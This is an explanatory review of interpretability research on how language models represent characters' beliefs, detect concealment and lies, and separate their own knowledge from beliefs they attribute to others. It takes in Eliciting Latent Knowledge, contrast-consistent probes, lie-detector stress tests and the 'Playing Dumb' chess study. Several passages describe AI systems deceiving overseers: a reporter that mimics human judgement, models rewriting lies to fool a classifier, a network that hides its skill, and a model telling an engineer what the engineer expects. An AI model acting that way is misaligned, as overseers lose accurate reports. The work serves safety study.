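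4. Attention then uses "second drink" to look back at the right word in the story and retrieve "coffee".

The researchers call this a lookback. It is like finding a book's shelf number and then using the number to fetch the book.

The best evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers took activations from the last token of another story, where Carla comes first and pours tea, and put them into the processing of the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", the answer from the other story. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This is what should happen if those layers contain only "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that had carried the word "tea" forward would not have answered "beer".

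The model uses a different lookback to track what the characters can see. Unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he doesn't know what she poured, and the right answer about his belief is "unknown". If the story adds that sentence, the answer becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives the added sentence its own ID and later uses this ID to retrieve information about Carla. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing activations only at that sentence or only at the later words had no effect, but replacing both did. This fits a mechanism where the sentence holds an address and the later words hold the matching pointer.

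These experiments are unusually detailed, and they support the third claim on the ladder, that the decoded information affects the output. But they used 80 stories at a time, all of which the model answered correctly, so they can't explain its failures. In the main stories, characters either know what a container holds or don't, and none has a false belief. The researchers also found the mechanism in BigToM stories, where characters can have false beliefs.

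### Beliefs, photographs and Python

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares how models handle beliefs, photographs and Python variables. A photograph, like a belief, can be out of date. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane, the picture still shows it on Elm Avenue. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps the old contents when `a` changes. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

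The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with its output from a different prompt. They chose pairs of prompts that separated two things a head might encode. For example, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story, and sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other. She thinks it is on Elm Avenue in both, but her belief is out of date only in the first. Swapping the output of a head that encodes where Alice thinks the truck is should have no effect. If the head instead encodes whether her belief has diverged from the world, the swap should push the answer towards Juniper Lane.

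The heads formed two largely separate groups, with those in layers 29 to 35 mostly tracking divergence and those in layers 36 to 46 mostly retrieving the answer. When the researchers changed both the divergence and the answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when they changed each one separately, with a correlation of 0.98. They found a similar division in Gemma-2-27B.

The divergence heads were also much the same across tasks. Their effects on beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with their effects on photographs and 0.87 with their effects on Python variables. To test whether the signals were interchangeable, Sahin and colleagues took directions from each task and used them to steer 22 of the heads in the others. They measured the effect in logits, the scores a network gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Directions taken from photographs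 shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for directions taken from beliefs themselves and 15.6 for directions from Python. (A shift of 23 logits multiplies the odds between two answers by about ten billion.)

The transfer was less complete in the other tasks. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of what the task's own direction achieved:

| Direction taken from | Answers about beliefs | Answers about photographs | Answers about Python |
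|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

If the network used exactly the same signal for every task, all of these numbers should be close to 100%. The signals clearly have a lot in common, but the low numbers mean that parts of them could be specific to each task. The researchers had chosen the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs, which may be why transfer worked best there.

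How the divergence signal controls the answer is less clear. In stories where the character knew about the change, adding such a signal in a later layer made the retrieval heads attend more to the old location, and the model gave the outdated answer 31% of the time. Subtracting the signal when the character had missed the change also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about as much as with a random direction. The model may already have stored much of the answer in other ways by that layer.

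### Does a general mechanism represent belief?

These results could mean that the model doesn't represent beliefs, only the difference between a stored version of something and its current version. In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region, responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that the brain has a mechanism specialised for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found nothing comparable in Qwen, but say they can't rule it out.

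But under Harding's criteria, described at the start, a representation can use activations that the network also uses for other purposes. A spreadsheet adds prices the same way it adds weights, and the sum of the prices is still an amount of money. Similarly, a general divergence signal could help represent David's belief if the network connects it to David and to the garage. The ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found could supply these connections. Two other papers also describe shared mechanisms. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes the difference between belief and reality to how a model routes information, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) extends this idea beyond belief.

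The more serious objection is that the model may treat David like a camera, which records what is in front of it and then stays the same. People also form beliefs from what others tell them, draw conclusions, forget things and fall for lies. In one of the three story templates that Sahin and colleagues used, Alice tells a friend by phone about her new hair colour, but the friend's belief still matches either the old colour or the current one, as a photograph would. The experiments also didn't test two characters with different outdated beliefs about the same thing.

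On this evidence, these models seem to represent where a character thinks an object is, at least in short stories that describe who saw what. Testing whether they represent belief in a fuller sense would take stories in which a character's belief differs from what a photograph shows. Suppose Marta sends David a message falsely claiming that she put the wine in the cellar. The message doesn't change a photograph of the garage, but David should now look in the cellar, where the wine has never been. A mechanism that only chooses between the old location and the current one can't produce that answer.

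## States that speakers conceal on purpose

The narrator tells readers of the story that Marta's message about the cellar is a lie, so they don't have to detect it, but David has only the message. Readers of emails, reviews and negotiations are usually in David's position, and the writers with the most to hide choose their words to stop readers from finding out.

Concealment is perfect if the speaker is exactly as likely to produce any given text as a sincere speaker in the same situation. The two states are then observationally equivalent, so the change in the reader's log-odds, $\Lambda$, is zero for every sentence, and neither more text nor a larger model helps to tell them apart. If one writer in 20 is hiding something, the best estimate of the probability that a particular writer is doing so stays at 5%, however much of their writing the reader sees. That 5% has to come from another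 source, since the texts would look the same if half of the writers were hiding something.

### How fast small traces add up

Most concealment is imperfect. Suppose that a certain cue, perhaps a phrase like "to be honest", appears in 30% of concealers' sentences and 20% of sincere speakers' sentences. A sentence with the cue multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and a sentence without it multiplies them by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Starting from even odds, one sentence with the cue raises the probability of concealment to 60%, and one without it lowers the probability to 47%. When the speaker really is concealing something, the average change in log-odds per sentence is

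$$0.3 \ln 1.5 + 0.7 \ln 0.875 \approx 0.028 \text{ nats}.$$

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. If the sentences are independent, the average concealer reaches this level after about 105 of them. The number rises steeply as the concealer gets closer to the sincere rate:

| Share of concealers' sentences with the cue | Evidence per sentence | Sentences needed for 95% |
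|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.028 nats | 105 |
| 25% | 0.0074 nats | 399 |
| 22% | 0.0012 nats | about 2,400 |
| 20% | 0 | never |

These are averages, and luck matters a lot. After 105 sentences at the 30% rate, the reader will have passed 95% confidence for only about half of concealers, and about 14% will still look more likely to be sincere than not. If only 5% of speakers are concealing something, the reader starts as far below even odds as 95% is above them, and so needs twice as many sentences, about 209. If the reader starts at even odds, ten independent cues of the same strength would reduce the 105 sentences to 11.

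The most doubtful assumption is that sentences are independent. Some sincere people say "to be honest" all the time, so finding it in 30% of a thousand of their sentences is evidence only of a habit. A reader needs to know how the same person writes when sincere. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* supports this with a model fitted only to the fact-checked tweets of the 45th US president, which predicted which of his tweets were factually incorrect better than existing general models did. But fact-checkers don't establish whether the author knew a claim was wrong, so some of the incorrect tweets may be honest mistakes.

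Training on text prediction also puts little pressure on a network to track such a weak cue. Suppose half of all speakers are concealers. A network that could identify them would assign the cue the right probability for each speaker, while a network that couldn't would always assign it 25%. The first network's predictions would be better by about 0.01 bits per sentence.

### Learning from lies that came out

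A network might still detect that speakers fall into two groups, one with a rate of 20% and the other with a rate of 30%. In principle, three sentences per speaker would be enough if there were a very large number of speakers. But nothing in those sentences would connect the 30% group with concealment.

Some documents contain both the words a speaker used to conceal a state and a disclosure of that state. A court record may quote an email and then establish that its author knew it was false. Confessions and diaries explain what someone was really thinking at the time, the narrator of a novel may reveal every character's secrets, and a record of a poker hand may end with the players' cards. To predict the disclosure, a network has to learn what the concealing words indicated. It can then apply this to words that nobody ever explains.

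If concealers' words were exactly like everyone else's, a network trained on a million confessions would learn only how often people conceal things, not how to tell who is doing it.

Training text sometimes includes the outcome of a case that the model later has to judge. A model that has read about a trial can recall the verdict without noticing any sign of deception in the testimony. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which language models did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but were right nearly 80% of the time on transcripts of real trials. Recall of the verdicts may be one reason for the difference.

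The lies that come out may also differ from those that don't. Suppose half of all concealers are clumsy and use the cue in 40% of their sentences, while the other half are skilled and use it in 20%, like sincere speakers. The average is still 30%. If the truth eventually comes out about 80% of the clumsy concealers and 20% of the skilled ones, the exposed group uses the cue in 36% of sentences and the unexposed group in 24%. A model that has learned about concealment only from the exposed group will compare 36% with 20%. When it reads someone from the unexposed group, the average evidence per sentence is

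$$0.24 \ln \frac{0.36}{0.20} + 0.76 \ln \frac{0.64}{0.80} \approx -0.029 \text{ nats}.$$

As this model processes more text from concealers who have not been exposed, the probability it assigns to their being sincere rises on average, even though they use the cue more often than sincere people do.

Poker is an extreme case of the same problem, because the bluffs on record are mostly the ones that failed. A successful bluff makes everyone else fold, and the bluffer usually doesn't show the cards. Fictional liars are probably unrepresentative too, since a novelist often wants the reader to notice the lie.

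### People and classifiers

People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they tended to believe people.

Such a judge is nearly useless in everyday settings, where lies are less common. If 50 out of 1,000 statements were lies, the judge would correctly flag about 24 of them but would also flag about 371 true statements. Only 6% of the flagged statements would be lies, compared with 5% of all statements.

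*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) used four meta-analyses to test whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the valid cues are weak. The results mostly supported the second explanation, since people's judgements largely follow valid cues.

Classifiers that learn from labelled lies do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 such models from 25 years of research. The average accuracy was 74.4% with equal numbers of lies and truths. Trained people who score statements against a list of criteria reach about 70%, so the researchers suggest a ceiling of 70–75%.

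These classifiers have several weaknesses that the average doesn't show. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, their expected accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would get by always guessing the more common class. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on average when a classifier was tested on a different dataset, and researchers had run this test for only 24% of models. The drop can be much larger. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (2018), Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues had people write true or false statements about their weekend plans. Their classifier was right more than 80% of the time in the first experiment, but only 63% of the time on new participants who did the same task.

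The labels are often doubtful as well. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements that somebody could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. A quarter used labels that researchers had inferred from sources such as court decisions or the impressions of human raters, who are barely better than chance at detecting lies. Another quarter used a well-known collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A classifier can do well on this collection partly by learning to distinguish the two sources.

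The proposed ceiling therefore reflects measurements on flawed datasets, and the true limit could be higher or lower. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, but this comparison covers only 12 reports, mostly with models that were given instructions but no further training. The search for studies ended in March 2025.

Markowitz and Levine had four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 statements, half of them lies, without labelled examples. Each prompt contained the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and half of the prompts also included passages from that theory's literature. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements, almost exactly the human accuracy rate.

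The models classified 32% of statements as truthful with one theory and 88% with another, but their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

Language models may pick up more about lying from ordinary text than their answers to prompts suggest. These answers are verbal reports, which were mostly less accurate than probes in the card games. Markowitz and Levine didn't probe the models' activations, so the models may have encoded useful cues but lacked information about which ones indicate lies in a particular setting, which labelled examples would provide.

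### Arguing against one's own belief

The datasets so far confound sincerity with content, since a lie about a hotel differs from an honest review in both. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tried to isolate the writer's belief. Each participant saw ten statements in contradictory pairs, such as the claims that camels store fat in their humps and that they store water there. Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments.

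An argument counts as deceptive if it contradicts what its author believes, whether or not it is correct. For example, someone who believes that camels store water in their humps would be deceptive if they argued that the humps store fat, even though that is true.

The final collection has 402 sincere and 402 deceptive arguments in English, and 484 of each in German. None of the linguistic cues from earlier research, such as fewer uses of "I" or less detail, correlated statistically significantly with deception in either language. Trained classifiers and prompted language models both performed close to chance. On an older collection of opinions about issues like euthanasia, the best trained model reached an $F_1$ score of nearly 0.8, where guessing gives about 0.5. Some prompted models reached 0.75 there when their prompts included labelled examples similar to the text being classified.

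Of the real writing in these studies, this comes closest to perfect concealment, but it doesn't show that there are no traces. A cue found in 30% of the deceptive texts and 20% of the sincere ones would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with deception, which is near the limit of what the researchers could detect with 804 texts after correcting for testing many cues. A reader might be able to use such a cue with a hundred texts by each author, but not with only one.

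The stakes were also low, and the participants were following instructions to argue a side. People who have their own reasons to lie may leave more traces of lying or take more care to avoid them.

What other people believe can provide a clue to whether a speaker is sincere, even when the wording doesn't. If 80% of people think camels store fat in their humps, someone who argues that they store water is probably insincere. The researchers chose statements on which people disagreed, which makes this clue weaker.

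### Lies between allies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control countries on a map of Europe. In each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players can break their promises, and a well-timed betrayal can decide the game. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from 12 games. The players labelled 842 of their own messages, or about 5%, as lies.

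Senders know best what they meant, so these labels are better than an outsider's guess, but they can be wrong or missing. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a game in which Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, labelled the message as true and later moved into Burgundy. The player may have been sincere and then changed their mind, or may have mislabelled the message. *PU-Lie* (2025), a lie-detection method for the same corpus, treats unlabelled messages as a mixture of truths and lies instead of assuming they are honest.

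*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two approaches on 1,000 of these messages, 80 of which were lies. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B received the message, the board positions and Cicero's prediction of the sender's next moves. Cicero is a Meta program that plays Diplomacy at a human level. Llama had no training on labelled lies. It flagged 45.5% of all messages as lies and caught 55% of the actual lies, but only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies. Flagging at random would have given 8%.

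Their own method uses the players' incentives. It extracts the proposed moves from a message and calculates three quantities with Cicero's estimates of future rewards:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bait | how much the recipient gains by accepting the proposal, if the sender keeps the promise |
| Switch | how much worse off the recipient is if the sender breaks the promise instead |
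| Edge | how much the sender gains when the recipient accepts and the sender follows another plan |

A classifier trained on labelled messages combines these numbers with a representation of the wording. It flagged 20 messages, of which 19 (95%) were lies, but missed the other 61 lies. In 41 of those, the method had found no proposal to evaluate. For messages from a different collection of games, people compared the senders' promises with their later moves and judged 73% of the flagged messages to be lies.

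With only nineteen lies and a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) that received no labels, the experiment doesn't isolate what the incentives contributed. It does illustrate how a reader can use the situation to detect a carefully worded lie. Even if Austria writes exactly what a loyal ally would write, Italy can still see Austria's armies and that Austria would profit from Italy's mistake. In terms of Bayes' rule, the situation changes the prior over Austria's plans even when the message has a $\Lambda$ of zero. A language model can use this information only if the text describes the situation and the model can work out what each side stands to gain.

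### What a detected lie leaves unknown

A reader who knows that a message is a lie may still not know what it hides. Suppose an army is equally likely to go to any of eight places, so specifying its destination takes 3 bits. If the reader learns only that the announced destination is false, seven remain, and the reader still lacks about 2.8 bits. When there are only two possibilities, as with the camels, detecting the lie also reveals the hidden belief. Most of the accuracy figures above come from choosing between "lie" and "truth", so they provide little evidence about recovering beliefs or plans with many possible values.

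Omissions make the gap wider. The employee from the first section, who writes to a client with complete confidence in a forecast, may be hiding a slight doubt or an expectation of disaster. A cue for insincerity could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a reader would need evidence about the forecast itself or about what the employee had seen, which is how readers infer the beliefs of characters in stories. (In The Chameleon the players know from the start that somebody is concealing ignorance, and have to find out who.)

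A system can also predict a speaker's hidden plan first and use it to detect lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried this by having Llama compare the sender's promised moves with the moves Cicero predicted, and flag a message when at least half of them differed. This method caught only 6.5% of lies, and 85% of its flags were wrong. A position often allows several reasonable moves, so a mismatch with one prediction is weak evidence of lying.

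### Speakers who expect a lie detector

So far the cue rates have been fixed, but a speaker who knows that readers look for a cue can use it less. At 25%, a reader needs about four times as much text to detect the speaker as at 30%, and at 20% the cue is useless. But a speaker who cuts the rate to 10% gives a reader who has noticed the change about 0.037 nats of evidence per sentence, more than the original 30% did.

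In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and a language model could rewrite statements to fool a classifier trained to detect lies. Both made the classifier less accurate. The model was better than people at making lies pass as truths, but worse at making truths look like lies. The rewriters could see the classifier's verdict after each attempt, which real liars usually can't.

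Even when the researchers asked the language model only to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, the classifier accepted about 35% of the lies as true, all of which it had previously identified correctly and with high confidence. The result comes from a single classifier, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme after any change to the statements. It is still a problem for lie detection in practice, because people now routinely have AI polish their emails and reviews, which may remove signs of deception that the writer never thought about.

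A model's knowledge of how people conceal things can go out of date, which rarely happens to its knowledge of grammar or geography. The confessions and court records in its training data describe how people lied before they expected a language model to read what they wrote.

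## Telling a model's own knowledge from the beliefs it attributes to others

A liar and a mistaken person can write the same false sentence. To tell them apart, a language model needs information about both what the writer believes and what is true. A researcher who finds one kind of information in the model's activations can easily mistake it for the other.

Suppose that a camel keeper who thinks the Earth is flat writes a blog. A direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones could track what the model has learned about the world, what the author believes, or what a typical reader would accept:

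| Statement | What the model has learned | What the author believes | What a typical reader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels are mammals | true | true | true |
| Camels store water in their humps | false | false | true |
| The Earth is flat | false | true | false |

Each statement has only two possible answers, so at least two of the three must agree on it, and telling all three apart takes both of the last two rows. Researchers usually train truth probes on statements like the first, where all three agree.

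*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the probes' labels are also a problem, because they record what is true, which a model may never have learned. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied such probes to a model's own answers. The scores seemed to reflect the model's judgement more than the facts, and they helped predict whether the model would retract an answer.

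### The diamond and the camera

The best-known version of this problem is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage, and the AI carries out plans whose results look good to them. But some plans might let a thief tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone.

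The predictor seems to have information about the tampering, because it predicted the misleading footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports which room that is in.
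- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Let $s$ be the predictor's internal state, $v$ the footage and actions, and $H(v)$ a person's answer after seeing them. Training adjusts the reporter $R$ to reduce

$$\sum_i \ell\big(R(s_i), H(v_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ penalises any difference between the reporter's answer and the person's. The human simulator outputs $H(v)$, so it matches every label. The direct translator matches every label for which the person was right. If people label only cases that they judge correctly, the two reporters have exactly the same loss.

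Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases, the translator disagrees with 20 labels and the simulator with none, so training favours the simulator. A million labels with the same error rate would contain 2,000 mistakes, and training would penalise the translator for each one.

One response is to reward a property that only the translator should have. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's state changes, since a simulator ignores everything except the footage and actions. But a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a lot without revealing anything the predictor had worked out.

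The thought experiment also assumes that the predictor has the information. Christiano and colleagues ensure this in their example by having the predictor reason with a Bayesian network, but they expect real predictors to be messier. The conditions for prediction discussed earlier suggest that a predictor may not always have this information. If a thief makes the camera play a recording, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond is, so a good predictor has to represent the recording but wouldn't predict any better by tracking the diamond. Even a perfect translator might then be able to report only that the camera isn't showing the room, though that would be enough to reject the plan.

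### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels favour the simulator, one might try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe reads the activations for both versions and gives each a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training the probe minimises the average over all questions of

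$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 50% would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises hesitation:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
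| 90% | 80% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe could also get a low loss by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No".

On ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of answers from a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe that finds what a model has learned should stay accurate when the model's answers get worse, but the prompts didn't mislead most of the other models,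 so this evidence comes largely from one model.

The method also can't show which of its two groups of statements is true. Swapping the "true" and "false" labels doesn't change a consistent probe's loss, just as a reader can't tell truthful speakers from consistent liars by text alone. When evaluating the method, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

### Alice thinks it is positive

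Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question has it. Let $h$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and take a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

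The feature could be whether the camel keeper would say yes or whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained without labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them learned to detect which word had been added. In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, even though a probe trained with labels could still recover the correct answer.

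As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could succeed without finding a representation of Alice's belief. Each version of the prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probe could detect whether that last word matched the one in Alice's opinion. A third experiment avoids this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. The prompt shows that she gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search predicted her wrong answer and the rest predicted the right one, though they differed only in their random starting values. Even here, a probe might be tracking which answer the examples make likely rather than what Alice believes.

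Burns has argued that a model would have only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people all help to predict text on the internet. So the better a model represents the people who write its training text, the more features will pass a consistency test, since most people don't believe both a statement and its negation.

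Later work found that consistency contributes little to the method's success. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with only one of the two loss terms, on five datasets where the full method works well. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone, and between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone. The confidence loss favours directions in which the activations vary most. These directions often separate true from false because the researchers built the pairs of texts to differ in that way. If something else varies more, the probe will tend to detect that instead.

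*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods for this weakness. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. When the prompt asked which political claims from a fact-checking website were correct, nearly every method's labels matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy.

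One method was to train a probe on labelled number comparisons in the hope that it would generalize to harder questions. This is close to the training strategy that Christiano and colleagues start from. The probe had the same problem with the political claims, and combining it with label-free methods helped only in some cases.

Other label-free methods also depend on what stands out to a model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers asked for the better of two poems but secretly preferred poems that mention the sun. Their method did no better than guessing. Nothing in the task revealed the preference, so no method could have succeeded, but a person's private opinion is often just as hard to guess.

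### Models in a role

Researchers can separate what a model has learned from what a character believes by having the model play that character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They compared false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an "aether", with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

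Training the model to speak as a figure raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Facts that people already accepted at the time scored 0.86. When challenged, these models defended only 14% of the figure's false claims. The direction that separated statements the figure would endorse from those the figure would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this shows only that the two are unrelated, which is still what one would expect if the model encoded the figure's beliefs and the truth separately.

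Further training may also change the model's own beliefs. After a model was trained on bad medical advice, which makes it misbehave well beyond medicine, its scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and it defended 56% of its false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the training partly changed what the model treats as true.

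They placed the statements in the user's message, so they did not test what happens when the model itself produces them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected answers from models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and paired them with the ordinary assistant's answers to the same questions. Because a probe might separate these answers by detecting the instruction to play a character, the researchers also placed both answers after that instruction.

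The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer as truer than a random false one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a lower number means the probe scores the false answer as truer more often than not. In the last column, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so.

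| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Private false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes looked good until both answers followed the same instruction, and then they tended to favour the character's falsehoods. This doesn't mean that they track the character's beliefs, because a false answer from a flat-earther also follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with sums where the wrong answer had the requested kind of brackets and the right answer didn't. All but one of the earlier probes usually preferred the wrong answer. (The exception came out backwards in other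 tests.)

The probe in the last row is the paper's own. Its training data include prompts with instructions to answer wrongly, so the model has to give a false answer to obey. The result is encouraging, but unknown confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the separate tests for confounders but only 0.171 on the characters' answers.

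The new probe can separate the first column of the camel table from the second, at least for these characters, but probably not from the third. The researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, and a typical reader would get most of the examples right too, such as whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Separating the first column from the third would require questions where the model has learned the right answer and most people are wrong.

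*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that a statement can also move considerably along these directions when the context includes sentences that should have no bearing on its truth. A shift in a probe's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's own belief has changed or that the model has adopted a character's view.

### A chess network set to a beginner's rating

A model can predict a person's mistake and still keep the information needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a player of a given rating would make in a given chess position. They used more than a million positions where the network predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

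The researchers trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. The network therefore encoded a threat about equally well whether it predicted a move that dealt with the threat or ignored it.

This alone is weak evidence about what the network could do, because the position determines all 172 concepts and the network receives the same position at every rating. Jiao and colleagues therefore retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move. In the lowest skill band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activations at the highest rating. The activations for a beginner must therefore contain most of the information needed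 to find the best move, in nearly the same form as those for an expert.

The researchers trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts and tested it on positions involving that concept. On positions involving other concepts, these layers mostly did worse than the original one, so they had not simply become better at chess. However, choosing the right layer for a position also supplied some information. In a different intervention, strengthening features linked to the relevant concept raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

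Maia-2 was given the players' skill, while Karvonen's chess network had to estimate it from the moves. The Maia-2 experiment is therefore evidence about how a network uses information about a person's skill, but it doesn't show that a network can infer skill from text. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way. Maia-2 is still a clear case of a network that predicts somebody's mistake while keeping the ability to correct it.

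### When the overseer is mistaken

The beliefs of the people who check a model's work matter most for AI safety. Suppose an engineer wrongly thinks a program is secure and asks a model whether it is. The model may have encoded both the flaw and the engineer's opinion, much as separate probes can decode a character's beliefs and an all-knowing reader's beliefs from the activations of a model reading a story. If the model answers "yes", it may have missed the flaw, or found it and given the answer the engineer expects. When the engineer is right, a "yes" is even less informative, because the model would give the same answer whether it relied on the truth or on the engineer's opinion.

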